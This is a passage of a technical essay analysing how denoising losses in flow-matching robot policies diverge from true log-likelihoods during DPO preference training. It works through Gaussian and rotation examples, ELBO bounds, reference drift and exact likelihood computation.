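The divergence is zero at $t=0$, so its value at $1-\eta$ is the integral of the right-hand side. Adding the entropy of $q_{1-\eta}$ gives the average negative log-likelihood of the slightly noised copies. Adding and subtracting $w(t)\|\delta_v\|^2$ inside the integral introduces the denoising loss, and the boundary residual vanishes as the cutoff shrinks. The proof requires smooth, positive densities and a straight path from Gaussian noise. It also applies to a flow with infinitely small steps, whereas Wu and colleagues' robot policy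 takes ten steps.

The derivative shows why a squared error is generally the wrong quantity. A velocity error changes the likelihood only through its component along the score error, but the denoising loss includes the whole error.

### A perfectly trained policy

Suppose the network is the best possible least-squares predictor of the velocity for the actions that the policy generates. Write $m(x)$ for the average of the actions that could have produced the noised copy $x$. The two errors are then

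$$\delta_v = \frac{a-m(x)}{1-t}, \qquad \delta_s = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{a-m(x)}{1-t}.$$

They point in the same direction, and their ratio is $t/(1-t)$. With this weight, the interior residual is zero for every action, and only the boundary residual separates the loss from the likelihood. Han, Sun and Lin call it the score-calibrated weight and write it as $(1-t)/t$ because their time runs in the opposite direction. Xue and colleagues give the same weight for the ELBO. With the ordinary weight of 1, the interior residual generally differs from action to action, even when the network fits as well as possible. Both weights have the same best network, because the least-squares prediction at each noise level does not depend on that level's weight, but the choice of weight matters when the loss is used to measure a single action.

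This exact relation at a perfect fit has a precedent. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (2023) extended a known identity between information and denoising error from averages to single points. For data with discrete values, *ItDPDM* (2025) writes the result as

$$-\log P(x) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^\infty \mathrm{mmse}(x,\gamma)\,d\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio and $\mathrm{mmse}(x,\gamma)$ is the squared error that the best possible denoiser makes on $x$ at that ratio.

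### A one-dimensional calculation

The following example is a fresh calculation and does not come from any of these papers. Take a perfectly trained policy whose action is a single number with distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. A noised copy has variance $V_t = (1-t)^2 + t^2$ across the policy's actions, and the best velocity prediction is $v(x,t) = \frac{2t-1}{V_t}\,x$. Substituting $x = (1-t)\epsilon + ta$ gives the velocity error for a fixed action:

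$$\delta_v = \frac{(1-t)\,a - t\,\epsilon}{V_t}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\delta_v^2 = \frac{(1-t)^2a^2 + t^2}{V_t^2}.$$

The integrals of $(1-t)^2/V_t^2$ and $t^2/V_t^2$ from 0 to 1 are equal by symmetry, and together they make $\int_0^1 dt/V_t = \pi/2$. The ordinary denoising loss is therefore

$$\ell(a) = \frac{\pi}{4}\,(a^2+1),$$

whereas the true negative log-likelihood is $\frac{a^2}{2} + \frac12\log 2\pi$. The surrogate makes every difference between two actions too large by a factor of $\pi/2$, about 1.57. For the actions 0 and 2, it gives 3.14 instead of 2.

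With the weight $t/(1-t)$, the coefficient of $a^2$ becomes

$$\int_0^1 \frac{t(1-t)}{V_t^2}\,dt = \frac12,$$

which is the correct value. The part that does not depend on $a$ grows without limit as the cutoff shrinks, but the entropy term falls at the same rate and offsets it. With a cutoff of 0.10, which Han, Sun and Lin use in their one- and two-dimensional tests, the coefficient is 0.494, and the boundary residual makes up the difference.

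The ordinary loss does little harm in this example. If preference training moved the policy to a perfectly trained $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$, the implicit reward of every action would again be too large by a factor of $\pi/2$. A $\beta$ of 100 would act like a $\beta$ of 157, and a researcher who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error would not notice.

### Why the error is not always a matter of scale

The factor depends on how widely the policy spreads its actions. For a perfectly trained policy $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$, the same calculation gives an ordinary loss of

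$$\ell(a) = \frac{\pi}{4}\Big(\frac{a^2}{\sigma} + \sigma\Big),$$

while the true value is $\frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma$ plus a constant. The factor is now $\pi\sigma/2$. At $\sigma = 1$ the surrogate makes differences between actions too large, and at $\sigma = 0.1$ it makes them more than six times too small.

An action chunk contains both wide and narrow dimensions. Suppose a policy has two independent coordinates, one with width 1 and one with width 0.1. Missing the centre by one standard deviation is equally improbable in either coordinate and adds 0.5 to the negative log-likelihood. In the ordinary loss, the same miss adds 0.79 in the wide coordinate and 0.08 in the narrow one. No single value of $\beta$ corrects both. When a plug is close to its socket, the narrow coordinates presumably decide success, since successful demonstrations have to agree on the sideways position but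 may differ in speed.

Preference training can also change the width of the policy's action distribution. If the width narrows from 1 to 0.1, the log-likelihood of an action at the centre rises by 2.3, but the ordinary loss falls by only 0.71. Further narrowing can raise the log-likelihood without limit, but it can lower the loss by at most another 0.08, because the loss can't go below zero.

Policies with several modes add another distortion. Suppose a policy passes an obstacle on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10% of the time, and both routes are narrow peaks of the same shape. The log-likelihoods at the two peaks differ by $\log 9$, about 2.2, however far apart the routes are, but the difference in ordinary loss is proportional to the distance between them. At high noise the network cannot distinguish which route a noised copy came from, so its best prediction lies between the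 two, closer to the common one. Doubling the distance quadruples the squared error of that prediction, but the network can then distinguish the routes at half the value of $t/(1-t)$. Together, these effects double the loss difference. With the score-calibrated weight they cancel, so the loss difference does not depend on the distance, in line with the identity for discrete data.

Preference pairs in a robot dataset come from many situations, but one $\beta$ applies to all of them. If the ordinary loss serves as the surrogate, a preference between two distant routes therefore counts for more than one between two nearby grasps, even when the change in probability is the same. Changing the units of the robot's commands also changes the differences in loss, because the added noise keeps its size, but it leaves every difference in log-likelihood unchanged.

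The score-calibrated weight would remove these distortions for a perfectly trained policy if the cutoff is much smaller than the finest detail in the action distribution. For a Gaussian of width 0.07 and a cutoff of 0.10, the calibrated loss captures only 28% of the true difference between two actions. Han, Sun and Lin encountered this problem on a test distribution with noise of that width. A smaller cutoff reduces this error, but the weight reaches 99 at $t=0.99$, so occasional samples near the finished action dominate the estimate.

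### What the ELBO results guarantee

In *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) proved that a denoising loss with the likelihood weighting, averaged over the data, is an upper bound on the average negative log-likelihood, up to a constant. This holds even when the network is imperfect. They also derived a version for a single data point, which is a continuous-time ELBO. The average bound becomes an equality if the network's output is the exact score of some diffusion process that ends in the chosen noise distribution, but they note that this condition is hard to satisfy in practice.

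The bound for a single point applies to any action, including a rejected one, but it limits the log-likelihood only from below. Lowering the loss on a preferred action raises the guaranteed minimum for its log-likelihood. When training raises the loss on a rejected action, that action's minimum falls, but its likelihood need not.

Both bounds apply to a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, not to the deterministic sampler that most flow-matching robot policies use. Song and colleagues note that improving the likelihood of the stochastic sampler is not guaranteed to improve that of the deterministic one. In *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved a bound for the deterministic sampler, but it requires controlling errors in the score's first and second derivatives as well as in the score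 itself. The denoising losses used in preference training do not measure the errors in either derivative.

In experiments, the bound did hold for the deterministic sampler. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, one of Song and colleagues' baseline models had an average negative log-likelihood of 3.16 bits per dimension and a bound of 3.28. Among models that differed only in their training weight, those with a smaller bound always had a better likelihood. This is good evidence for using the loss to compare models on average. But the gap of 0.12 bits per dimension adds up to about 370 bits for a 3,072-dimensional image, far more than the few units of margin that determine a DPO update. Most of that gap would have to cancel between the four terms of the preference loss, and the bound does not guarantee this.

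*Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) compares losses that use other weights with the ELBO, which weights all noise levels equally on the paper's scale. Ordinary flow matching has a relative weight of $(1-t)/t$, which falls steadily as the noise decreases. The paper proves that any loss whose weight falls in this way equals, up to a constant, an average of negative ELBOs for noised copies of the data. The key step is an integration by parts that turns the weight at each noise level into a probability of choosing that level. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) also works through this step.

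For a perfectly trained flow-matching policy, their argument gives the ordinary loss as

$$\ell(a) = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{t^2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\,dt .$$

For the policy $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, this again gives the coefficient $\pi/4$. The ordinary loss therefore measures how probable blurred versions of the action are, averaged over many noise levels. Two actions a few millimetres apart have almost the same blurred versions except at the lowest noise levels, so their ordinary losses may differ less than their likelihoods do.

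Such weights can be preferable for other purposes. On small ImageNet images, Kingma and Gao replaced a common weighting with a steadily falling one and improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality, from 1.85 to 1.68 (lower is better). Song and colleagues found that likelihood weighting tended to make FID slightly worse and made the loss much noisier. On CIFAR-10, the variance of the loss after training was 98.48, which fell to 0.068 when they sampled noise levels more often where the weight was large. These experiments show that a weight chosen for sample quality may not be suitable for measuring likelihood, but they used images, so they don't settle which weight produces better robot actions.

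### From one likelihood to a ratio

DPO uses differences between a trained and a reference policy, so errors common to both cancel. Subtracting the decomposition for one policy from that for the other gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = J_w^{\mathrm{ref}}(a) - J_w^{\theta}(a) - \Delta G_w(a) - \Delta B_\eta(a),$$

where $\Delta$ means the trained policy's value minus the reference's. The entropy term drops out. Han, Sun and Lin derive this for reinforcement learning, where the earlier policy takes the place of the reference. A method called Flow Policy Optimization uses the exponential of the loss difference there as a probability ratio. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), which uses that method for flow-matching action policies, states that the result is a surrogate and not the exact ratio.

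The algebra is the same for DPO, but its margin subtracts the rejected action's log-ratio from the preferred action's. Residual changes that are equal for both actions therefore cancel, and the margin is wrong by $\beta$ times the difference between the two changes.

When training begins, the two policies are identical and all residual changes are zero. Han, Sun and Lin call this "only a zero-order equality" because the surrogate and the true log-ratio have the same value there but may have different slopes. In the Gaussian example, moving the mean by a small $\mu$ changes the log-ratio of action $a$ by $a\mu$ and the surrogate by $\frac{\pi}{2}a\mu$. The first gradient step therefore has the wrong size, and with a less regular policy it can also have the wrong direction.

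Afterwards, nothing in the preference loss makes the residuals cancel. The score-calibrated weight works because the two errors are proportional for a best least-squares predictor. Preference training doesn't fit such a predictor, since it rewards the network for predicting the velocity badly on noised copies of rejected actions. The imitation loss on demonstrations counteracts this, but it acts mainly on the demonstrated motions and gives no guarantee for the rejected ones.

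Han, Sun and Lin give a simple example of a network away from its optimum, one that always predicts zero velocity. The policy then outputs its starting noise unchanged, so its actions follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. For action 0, the interior residual with the score-calibrated weight is $(1-\eta)^2/2$, which is close to one half instead of zero.

The perfectly trained policy in the earlier calculation has the same action distribution as the zero-velocity network, so the true log-ratio between them is zero for every action and any margin comes from the residuals. Suppose the zero-velocity network is the reference and training produces the perfectly trained one. The ordinary loss falls from $a^2+1$ to $\frac{\pi}{4}(a^2+1)$, a drop of 0.21 for action 0 and 1.07 for action 2. If action 2 is preferred, the surrogate gives a margin of $0.86\beta$ although the policy's behaviour has not changed. With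 the score-calibrated weight and a cutoff of 0.10, the false margin grows to about $3.6\beta$. A useful reference policy would fit far better than the zero-velocity network, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and not its usual size. Han, Sun and Lin also construct a case in which the reference is perfectly trained and adding a rotation to its velocity field changes the loss but not the actions.

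Keeping the trained policy near its reference could plausibly limit the error. Han, Sun and Lin suggest that closeness may reduce the residual changes under further continuity assumptions, but they do not prove a bound. Wu and colleagues replace the reference after each round, which resets the changes to zero, but only relative to the new reference. The log-ratio to the original policy is the sum of the log-ratios from all the rounds, so it still includes the errors from earlier rounds.

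## How the loss can fall without the preference being learned

A preference pair can reach a large margin under a likelihood surrogate even though the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. The cause is the likelihood gap. Write $S_\theta(s,a)$ for the surrogate, which is an ELBO in some methods and $-\tfrac12\ell_\theta(s,a)$ in the implicit reward that Wu and colleagues use. It equals the true log-likelihood minus the gap $D_\theta(s,a)$:

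$$S_\theta(s,a) = \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) - D_\theta(s,a).$$

With an ELBO, the gap is never negative. With an ordinary denoising loss it can have either sign.

### Four ways to widen the margin

Substituting this into the margin, with $\Delta$ again for the trained policy's value minus the reference's, gives

$$m = \beta\big[\Delta\log\pi(a^w\mid s) - \Delta\log\pi(a^l\mid s) - \Delta D(s,a^w) + \Delta D(s,a^l)\big].$$

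The margin grows if the preferred action becomes more likely or its gap shrinks, or if the rejected action becomes less likely or its gap widens. With $\beta = 1$, such a change of 2 in either action's log-likelihood or gap lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.127. Only the changes in likelihood affect what the robot does, and lowering the loss through the gaps is surrogate exploitation.

Gradient descent moves the weights along

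$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^w\mid s) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^l\mid s) - \nabla D_\theta(s,a^w) + \nabla D_\theta(s,a^l)\big].$$

All four terms have the same weight, so nothing in the update favours learning the preference over changing the gaps.

A small step can even make the true preference worse. Let $u$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a^w\mid s) - \log\pi_\theta(a^l\mid s)$ and $d$ the gradient of $D_\theta(s,a^w) - D_\theta(s,a^l)$. The step follows $u - d$. It changes the margin in proportion to $\|u-d\|^2$, which is never negative, but it changes the true difference in log-likelihood in proportion to

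$$\|u\|^2 - u\cdot d .$$

This expression is negative when the weight changes needed to learn the preference also raise the gap difference, and by a larger amount. It resembles the expression for likelihood displacement, but the outcome is worse because the policy can shift towards the rejected action relative to the preferred one while the loss falls. Under displacement with exact likelihoods, the policy still shifts towards the preferred action relative to the rejected one.

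The Diffusion-DPO loss can fall even when denoising gets worse for both the preferred and the rejected sample, as long as it gets worse by more for the rejected one. Li and colleagues describe the method as improving the denoising of preferred samples more than that of rejected ones, but that is only one way to lower the loss. The same applies to ELBOs in language models. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) used DPO on 1.5 million pairs to train a model that fills in masked words, like the one Zhu and colleagues studied. It replaced the log-likelihoods of both responses with ELBOs, each estimated from a single random draw.

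### The double-drift argument

*DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses surrogate exploitation in online reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own actions. Each action gets an advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse it did than expected. Training raises the ELBO of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the ELBO of the others. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) applies this method to robots by lowering an action's denoising loss when its advantage is positive and raising it when the advantage is negative.

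For good actions, the surrogate has a reasonable defence. McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, compare the current policy with an earlier one and factor the surrogate ratio:

$$\frac{\exp(\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta)}{\exp(\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{old}})} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s)}\cdot\frac{\exp(D_{\mathrm{old}})}{\exp(D_\theta)}.$$

They argue that maximising the ratio makes the action more likely and shrinks the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, both of which help. But the ratio can also rise when the action becomes less likely, if the gap shrinks enough. For example, if the log-likelihood falls from −4 to −5 and the gap shrinks from 3 to 1, the ELBO rises from −7 to −6. The smaller gap does make the ELBO a more accurate surrogate for the log-likelihood.

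Lowering the ELBO of a bad action does not guarantee that the action becomes less likely. Jiang and colleagues point out that training can lower the ELBO by widening the gap between it and the log-likelihood, which damages the model's denoising. They call this "cheating".

They describe the process as a double drift, in which the ELBO first diverges from the log-likelihood, and then its gradient diverges from the gradient that would improve the policy. If the ELBO is exact for some action, its gap there is at its minimum of zero. The gap's gradient is then also zero (provided the gap varies smoothly with the weights), so the surrogate gives the correct gradient. A well-trained policy would therefore begin with good updates that get worse as training loosens the bound.

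Two of their steps need qualification. They assume that a large gap automatically causes an error in the gradient, but the error depends on how the gap changes with the weights. A gap that stayed at 3 for all weights would cause no error. They also describe the ideal flow-matching policy as one with zero denoising loss, which is possible only if the policy always produces the same action in a given situation. The perfectly trained one-dimensional Gaussian policy has a loss of $\pi/4$ at its most probable action, and with the ordinary loss, even its first gradient step is the wrong size. A flow-matching policy trained with the ordinary loss may therefore lack the accurate start that the argument assumes.

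Jiang and colleagues do not study DPO, so applying their argument to DPO's rejected action is an inference, though a small one, because DPO also lowers that action's surrogate. An online method generates new actions after each update, so if a bad action is still likely, the policy will produce it again and training will penalise it again. Offline DPO lacks this correction because it keeps using the stored pairs. Wu and colleagues do collect new pairs, but only between rounds.

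DPO also multiplies each pair's update by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the surrogate margin. If changes in the gaps alone raise a pair's margin from 0 to 6, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.0025. The pair then contributes almost nothing to further training, even though the policy has not learned the preference.

### Why the rejected action is more exposed

The gap between the log-likelihood and its ELBO can't go below zero, so shrinking it for the preferred action can add at most $\beta D_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a^w)$ to the margin, while widening it for the rejected action can add any amount.

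The ordinary denoising loss has a similar asymmetry because a squared error can't be negative. Suppose the reference has a loss of 0.10 on both actions and $\beta/2 = 10$:

| Change during training | Loss on preferred action | Loss on rejected action | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Perfect denoising of the preferred action | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.313 |
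| Worse denoising of the rejected action only | 0.10 | 0.70 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| Worse denoising of both actions | 0.30 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.0025 |

Improving the preferred action alone gives a margin of at most 1. If the losses instead rise to 0.30 for the preferred action and 0.90 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards are −2 and −8, and the margin is 6. The DPO loss is then more than a hundred times smaller than at a margin of 1, even though the network denoises both actions worse than the reference did. These figures don't determine how the true likelihoods changed. The rejected action may have become much less likely, or the network may only have become a worse denoiser near it.

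The limit on the preferred side is $\frac{\beta}{2}\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a^w)$, so it matters less when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 2{,}500$, a value typical of image models, the limit in this example would be 125, far more than is needed to bring the DPO loss close to zero. But the gradients are still lopsided. The gradient of a squared error with respect to the prediction is twice the error, so the push towards the preferred action weakens as its error shrinks, and the push away from the rejected action strengthens as its error grows. When the loss on the rejected action rises from 0.10 to 0.90, the push away from it triples, before the factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales it down.

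Exact likelihoods have part of this asymmetry too. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that, for language models, lowering the rejected response's probability is enough to minimize the loss, whatever happens to the preferred response. The logarithm contributes to this because the same change in probability matters more when the probability is small. Raising a probability by 0.01 from 0.10 changes its logarithm by 0.10, but lowering one by 0.01 from 0.02 changes it by 0.69. Still, lowering the exact likelihood of the rejected response makes a language model less likely to generate it, which lowering a surrogate doesn't guarantee.

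Language models and robot policies also differ in how far the implicit reward of the preferred output can rise. It is limited in a language model, which can't give a response a probability above 1. A policy over continuous actions can concentrate ever more density around the preferred action, so the reward would have no upper limit with exact likelihoods, but the denoising loss introduces one.

*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad et al., 2025) addresses the asymmetry for language models that fill in masked words. It maximises the ELBO of good responses and minimises an upper bound on the log-likelihood of bad ones, which limits how likely the bad ones can be. DPO could similarly use an upper bound on the rejected action's log-likelihood under the trained policy. Apart from a constant that depends on the frozen reference, the surrogate margin could then never exceed the true margin, so a large surrogate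 margin would guarantee a large true one.

Estimates of the upper bound from a few samples are biased because its formula takes the logarithm of an average, and Wang and colleagues mix it with the ELBO to stabilise training. They derived the bound for masked text, and it doesn't apply directly to continuous robot actions. Jiang and colleagues also object that a valid bound on the objective doesn't guarantee a correct gradient at each step. Wang and colleagues report Sudoku accuracy 27 percentage points above that of the previous best reinforcement-learning method for masked-text models, but they changed the masking procedure as well as the bound, so this comparison doesn't show how much the upper bound contributed.

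### A rotation that changes the loss but not the actions

A two-dimensional example shows that exploitation can account for the whole margin. *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* proves a version of this result for one action, at the centre of the distribution, with the score-calibrated weight. The calculation below is new and extends the result to the ordinary loss, other actions and a DPO pair.

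Take a perfectly trained reference policy whose action is a point in the plane with distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$. Its velocity field $v(x,t)$ has the same form as in one dimension. Now add a rotation:

$$v_\kappa(x,t) = v(x,t) + \kappa R x,$$

where $R$ turns a vector by 90 degrees and $\kappa$ is the speed of rotation. Each sample now also circles the origin on its way from noise to action and has turned by $\kappa$ radians when it arrives. The distribution at every moment is equally dense in all directions, so the circling leaves it unchanged. The trained and reference policies generate the same distribution of actions, and the true log-ratio is zero for every action.

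The denoising loss does change. On a noised copy $x = (1-t)\epsilon + ta$, the prediction error becomes $\delta_v - \kappa Rx$. The cross term in its square averages to zero, because $Rx$ is perpendicular to $x$ and the noise has no preferred direction. This leaves an increase of $\kappa^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ at each noise level, so the loss on action $a$ rises by

$$\kappa^2\int_0^1\big(t^2\|a\|^2 + 2(1-t)^2\big)\,dt = \frac{\kappa^2\,(\|a\|^2+2)}{3}.$$

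Put the preferred action at the origin and the rejected one at $\|a^l\|^2 = 3$. Their losses rise by $\frac23\kappa^2$ and $\frac53\kappa^2$, so the margin is

$$m = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\kappa^2 .$$

The margin grows without limit as the rotation speeds up. With $\beta = 100$ and $\kappa = 0.3$, a turn of about 17 degrees, the margin is 4.5 and the DPO loss is 0.011. At $\kappa = 2\pi$, every sample makes a full circle and ends where it would have ended without the rotation, so the trained policy turns each noise sample into the same action as the reference. The margin is still close to 2,000.

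At $\kappa = 0.3$, the implicit rewards are −3 for the preferred action and −7.5 for the rejected one. Wu and colleagues plotted the same pattern for plain DPO, but here neither likelihood has changed.

The score-calibrated weight makes this example worse, because with a cutoff of 0.10 the same rotation produces a margin about 2.3 times as large. A stochastic sampler doesn't help. *Gaussian Flow Dynamics* (2026) proves that the condition for a field to leave a Gaussian unchanged does not depend on how much noise the sampler adds.

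An imitation term limits the exploit without preventing it. If the demonstrations follow $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, the rotation raises their average denoising loss by $\frac43\kappa^2$. If this loss has a weight of 1, $\beta$ is 100, and training can change only the rotation, the total loss is lowest at $\kappa \approx 0.27$, where the rotation still provides a margin of 3.6. Han, Sun and Lin prove a related result for a single action with a negative advantage. They penalise the rotation directly and show that, if the penalty is weak enough, the best solution still has a nonzero rotation and an unchanged likelihood.

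The example has several limits:

- It fails if the rejected action is closer to the centre than the preferred one. The rotation then makes the margin negative, and training would suppress it. A rotation confined to a region around the centre could still work, because the speed may vary with distance from the centre without changing the distribution.
- The margin is flat at $\kappa = 0$, so the average gradient doesn't start the rotation. Sampling noise can start it, since a single draw of time and noise usually gives a nonzero gradient, and the average gradient then strengthens it.
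- The distribution is exactly unchanged only with infinitely small steps. With ten steps, a rotation of $\kappa = 0.3$ widens it by about half a percent, but one of $\kappa = 5$ makes it roughly three times as wide.
- A real network could also widen the margin by learning the preference. The example gives no indication of how training would divide its effort between the two.

Other distributions allow similar changes. Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, give the general condition. Adding a field $r$ leaves the density $p_t$ unchanged if

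$$\nabla\cdot r + r\cdot\nabla\log p_t = 0,$$

which means that the added flow brings as much probability into every small region as it takes out. They show that any velocity field of finite average size splits uniquely into a gradient part and a part that meets this condition. When the average runs over the policy's own samples, the squared error splits in the same way, into an error that affects the samples and one that does not. Ordinary training reduces both. In DPO, the rejected action's error enters with the opposite sign, so increasing the harmless part can lower the loss.

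*Density-Level Backward Error for Low-NFE Generative Flows* (2026) notes that in one dimension the only such field is zero. Samples on a line can't circle, so any extra velocity changes how much probability lies on each side of a point. Higher dimensions allow many such fields. For a Gaussian, *Gaussian Flow Dynamics* shows that the linear ones correspond exactly to the skew-symmetric matrices. In 1,000 dimensions, the size of Wu and colleagues' action chunks, such a matrix has 499,500 free entries, and a network could use a different matrix at every noise level. A trained robot policy won't be exactly Gaussian, but this gives an idea of how many changes to the velocity field could affect the denoising loss without affecting the actions.

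### Reference drift

The gap also makes it harder to tell how far the policy has moved from its reference. Part of the difficulty comes from DPO itself, which replaces a KL penalty on everything the policy generates with a loss on the stored pairs. Two policies with the same densities at the stored actions have the same DPO loss, even if their densities differ elsewhere.

Suppose the reference policy takes a familiar route 97% of the time, and a preferred route, a rejected route and an unrecorded route 1% of the time each. Training lowers the rejected route to 0.1% and leaves the preferred one at 1%. If the familiar route gains the other 0.9 percentage points, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.007. If the familiar route instead falls to 1% and the unrecorded route rises to 97.9%, the divergence is 4.4. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, even with exact likelihoods.

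The policy can also move too far in the right direction. Suppose one action coordinate of the reference policy follows $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ in millimetres, with the correction at +1 and the failed motion at −1. If training moves the mean to $\mu$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the exact margin is $2\beta\mu$. At $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is 0.127 when the mean reaches the correction, and it continues to fall as the policy overshoots. At $\mu = 5$ the loss is below 0.0001, although the policy's average action is 4 mm past the correction and the KL divergence is 12.5. A larger $\beta$ slows the overshoot, because at $\beta = 10$ the margin is already 20 when $\mu = 1$ and almost no gradient remains.

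Broad data would remove much of this freedom. If people compared actions from everywhere in the policy's range, and their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons would determine the log-ratio up to a constant and therefore the whole policy. But robot corrections supply very few comparisons for any one state, so whether the policy remains unchanged elsewhere depends mostly on how the network generalises from the stored actions and on the demonstrations that researchers mix in.

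Wu and colleagues group every action except the stored two into one set and assign that set an implicit reward. In a continuous action space, the set has probability 1 under both policies, so its reward is zero and they drop the term. Dropping it is correct, but the reward would be zero for any pair of policies, however much probability had moved within the set. Their method also includes a proximal regulariser, which keeps implicit rewards near zero but applies only to actions in the training data.

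All of this could also happen with exact likelihoods, but the surrogate adds an unreliable measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. With exact likelihoods, a researcher could average the log-ratios of actions sampled from the trained policy to get an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. The same procedure with denoising losses averages $\frac12(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}} - \ell_\theta)$. For the rotated Gaussian policy, this gives $-\frac23\kappa^2$, although the true divergence is zero and a KL divergence can't be negative.

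The false negative contribution can hide real movement. Suppose training shifts the mean of the two-dimensional policy by $\mu$ and adds a rotation about the moving centre. The true divergence is $\frac12\|\mu\|^2$, but the estimate from denoising losses is

$$\frac{\pi}{8}\|\mu\|^2 - \frac23\kappa^2 .$$

With $\kappa = 1$ and $\|\mu\| = 1.30$, the estimate is zero, even though the policy's average action has moved by 1.3 standard deviations and the true divergence is 0.85.

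The KL divergence between whole denoising chains is a safer measure of drift. It is an upper bound on the divergence between the action distributions, so it won't understate drift, though it can overstate it. But estimating it requires recorded runs of the trained policy, which offline training on stored pairs doesn't provide.

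## Tests in which the true likelihood can be computed

To measure how much training makes a surrogate diverge from the true likelihood, researchers need models for which they can compute both. They can do so for small flow models.

### How to compute the likelihood of a flow

As a sample moves along its path, its density falls where the flow spreads neighbouring samples apart and rises where the flow squeezes them together. The rate depends on the divergence of the velocity field:

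$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_t(a_t) = -\nabla\cdot v_\theta(a_t,t\mid s).$$

To get the likelihood of an action $a$, one starts at $a_1 = a$, solves the flow backwards to the noise $a_0$ it came from, and adds up the divergence on the way:

$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \log\mathcal{N}(a_0;0,I) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v_\theta(a_t,t\mid s)\,dt.$$

For the perfectly trained policy $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$, the path leads from $a$ back to $a/\sigma$ and the divergence integrates to $\log\sigma$, so the formula gives the correct density. The computed likelihood is also the same at every speed of the rotation that made the denoising loss misleading, because the added field $\kappa Rx$ has zero divergence and does not change any sample's distance from the centre.

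The divergence is the trace of the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of partial derivatives of the velocity. For a chunk of 1,000 numbers, computing the trace exactly takes 1,000 matrix-vector products per step. A random projection estimates the trace with one product per step. If $z$ is a vector of independent random signs, $z^\top J z$ equals the trace on average, and automatic differentiation can compute $z^\top J$ without building the whole matrix.

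The estimate is correct on average but can be noisy. Suppose every off-diagonal entry of a symmetric 1,000-dimensional Jacobian is 0.01. The estimate from one projection then has a standard deviation of about 14, and with fresh signs at each of ten steps, the log-likelihood estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.5. Using the same signs for the trained policy and the reference would cancel much of this noise when the two policies are similar.

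A second error comes from the step size, because the formula assumes infinitely small steps. For the policy $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, ten equal Euler steps give actions with a standard deviation of 0.88 instead of 1. Using smaller steps in the likelihood calculation would give the likelihood of a slightly different policy from the one on the robot. Computing the exact density of the ten-step sampler requires inverting each step and computing a full determinant, which the trace only approximates.

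All this takes more computation during training. The reference policy's likelihoods for stored actions can be computed once, but the trained policy's change with every update. DPO also needs the gradient of the trained policy's likelihoods, which requires differentiating through the whole backward path and through derivatives of the network.

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models*, call computing the exact likelihood infeasible for online training of a VLA. They instead use the decrease in an action's denoising loss, assuming that a lower loss goes with a higher density. They standardise these decreases within each batch, which removes the batch average. An action whose loss has fallen can therefore count as less likely if the losses of the other actions fell further.

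### Models trained on a fixed distribution

*When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* gives the most direct comparison. Its decomposition theorem separates the likelihood into a denoising loss and residuals. Han, Sun and Lin trained small flow networks for 500,000 steps on distributions with known densities. These were mixtures of Gaussians in 1 to 32 dimensions and two curved shapes in the plane, a banana and a pair of interlocking moons. They solved the flow numerically to get the likelihood of individual points and compared it with the denoising loss plus the entropy term.

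The table gives mean absolute errors. The last column gives the error after adding the estimated interior residual to the calibrated loss and comparing the sum with the likelihood of slightly noised copies. Using noised copies removes the boundary residual from the comparison.

| Distribution | Ordinary loss | Calibrated loss | Calibrated loss with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D mixture | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.199 |
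| 2D mixture and banana | 1.294 | 0.377 | 0.350 |
| 2D two moons | 0.580 | 0.895 | 0.302 |
| 4D mixture | 2.001 | 1.081 | 1.028 |
| 8D mixture | 3.447 | 1.387 | 1.238 |
| 16D mixture | 8.108 | 2.000 | 1.711 |
| 32D mixture | 19.402 | 3.012 | 2.290 |

The score-calibrated weight brings the loss much closer to the likelihood, as the theory predicts for a well-fitted network. The choice of weight matters when the loss is evaluated after training, but hardly at all during training. In one dimension, networks trained with either weight had nearly the same errors. The two-moons dataset is the exception because its detail is finer than the cutoff of 0.10.

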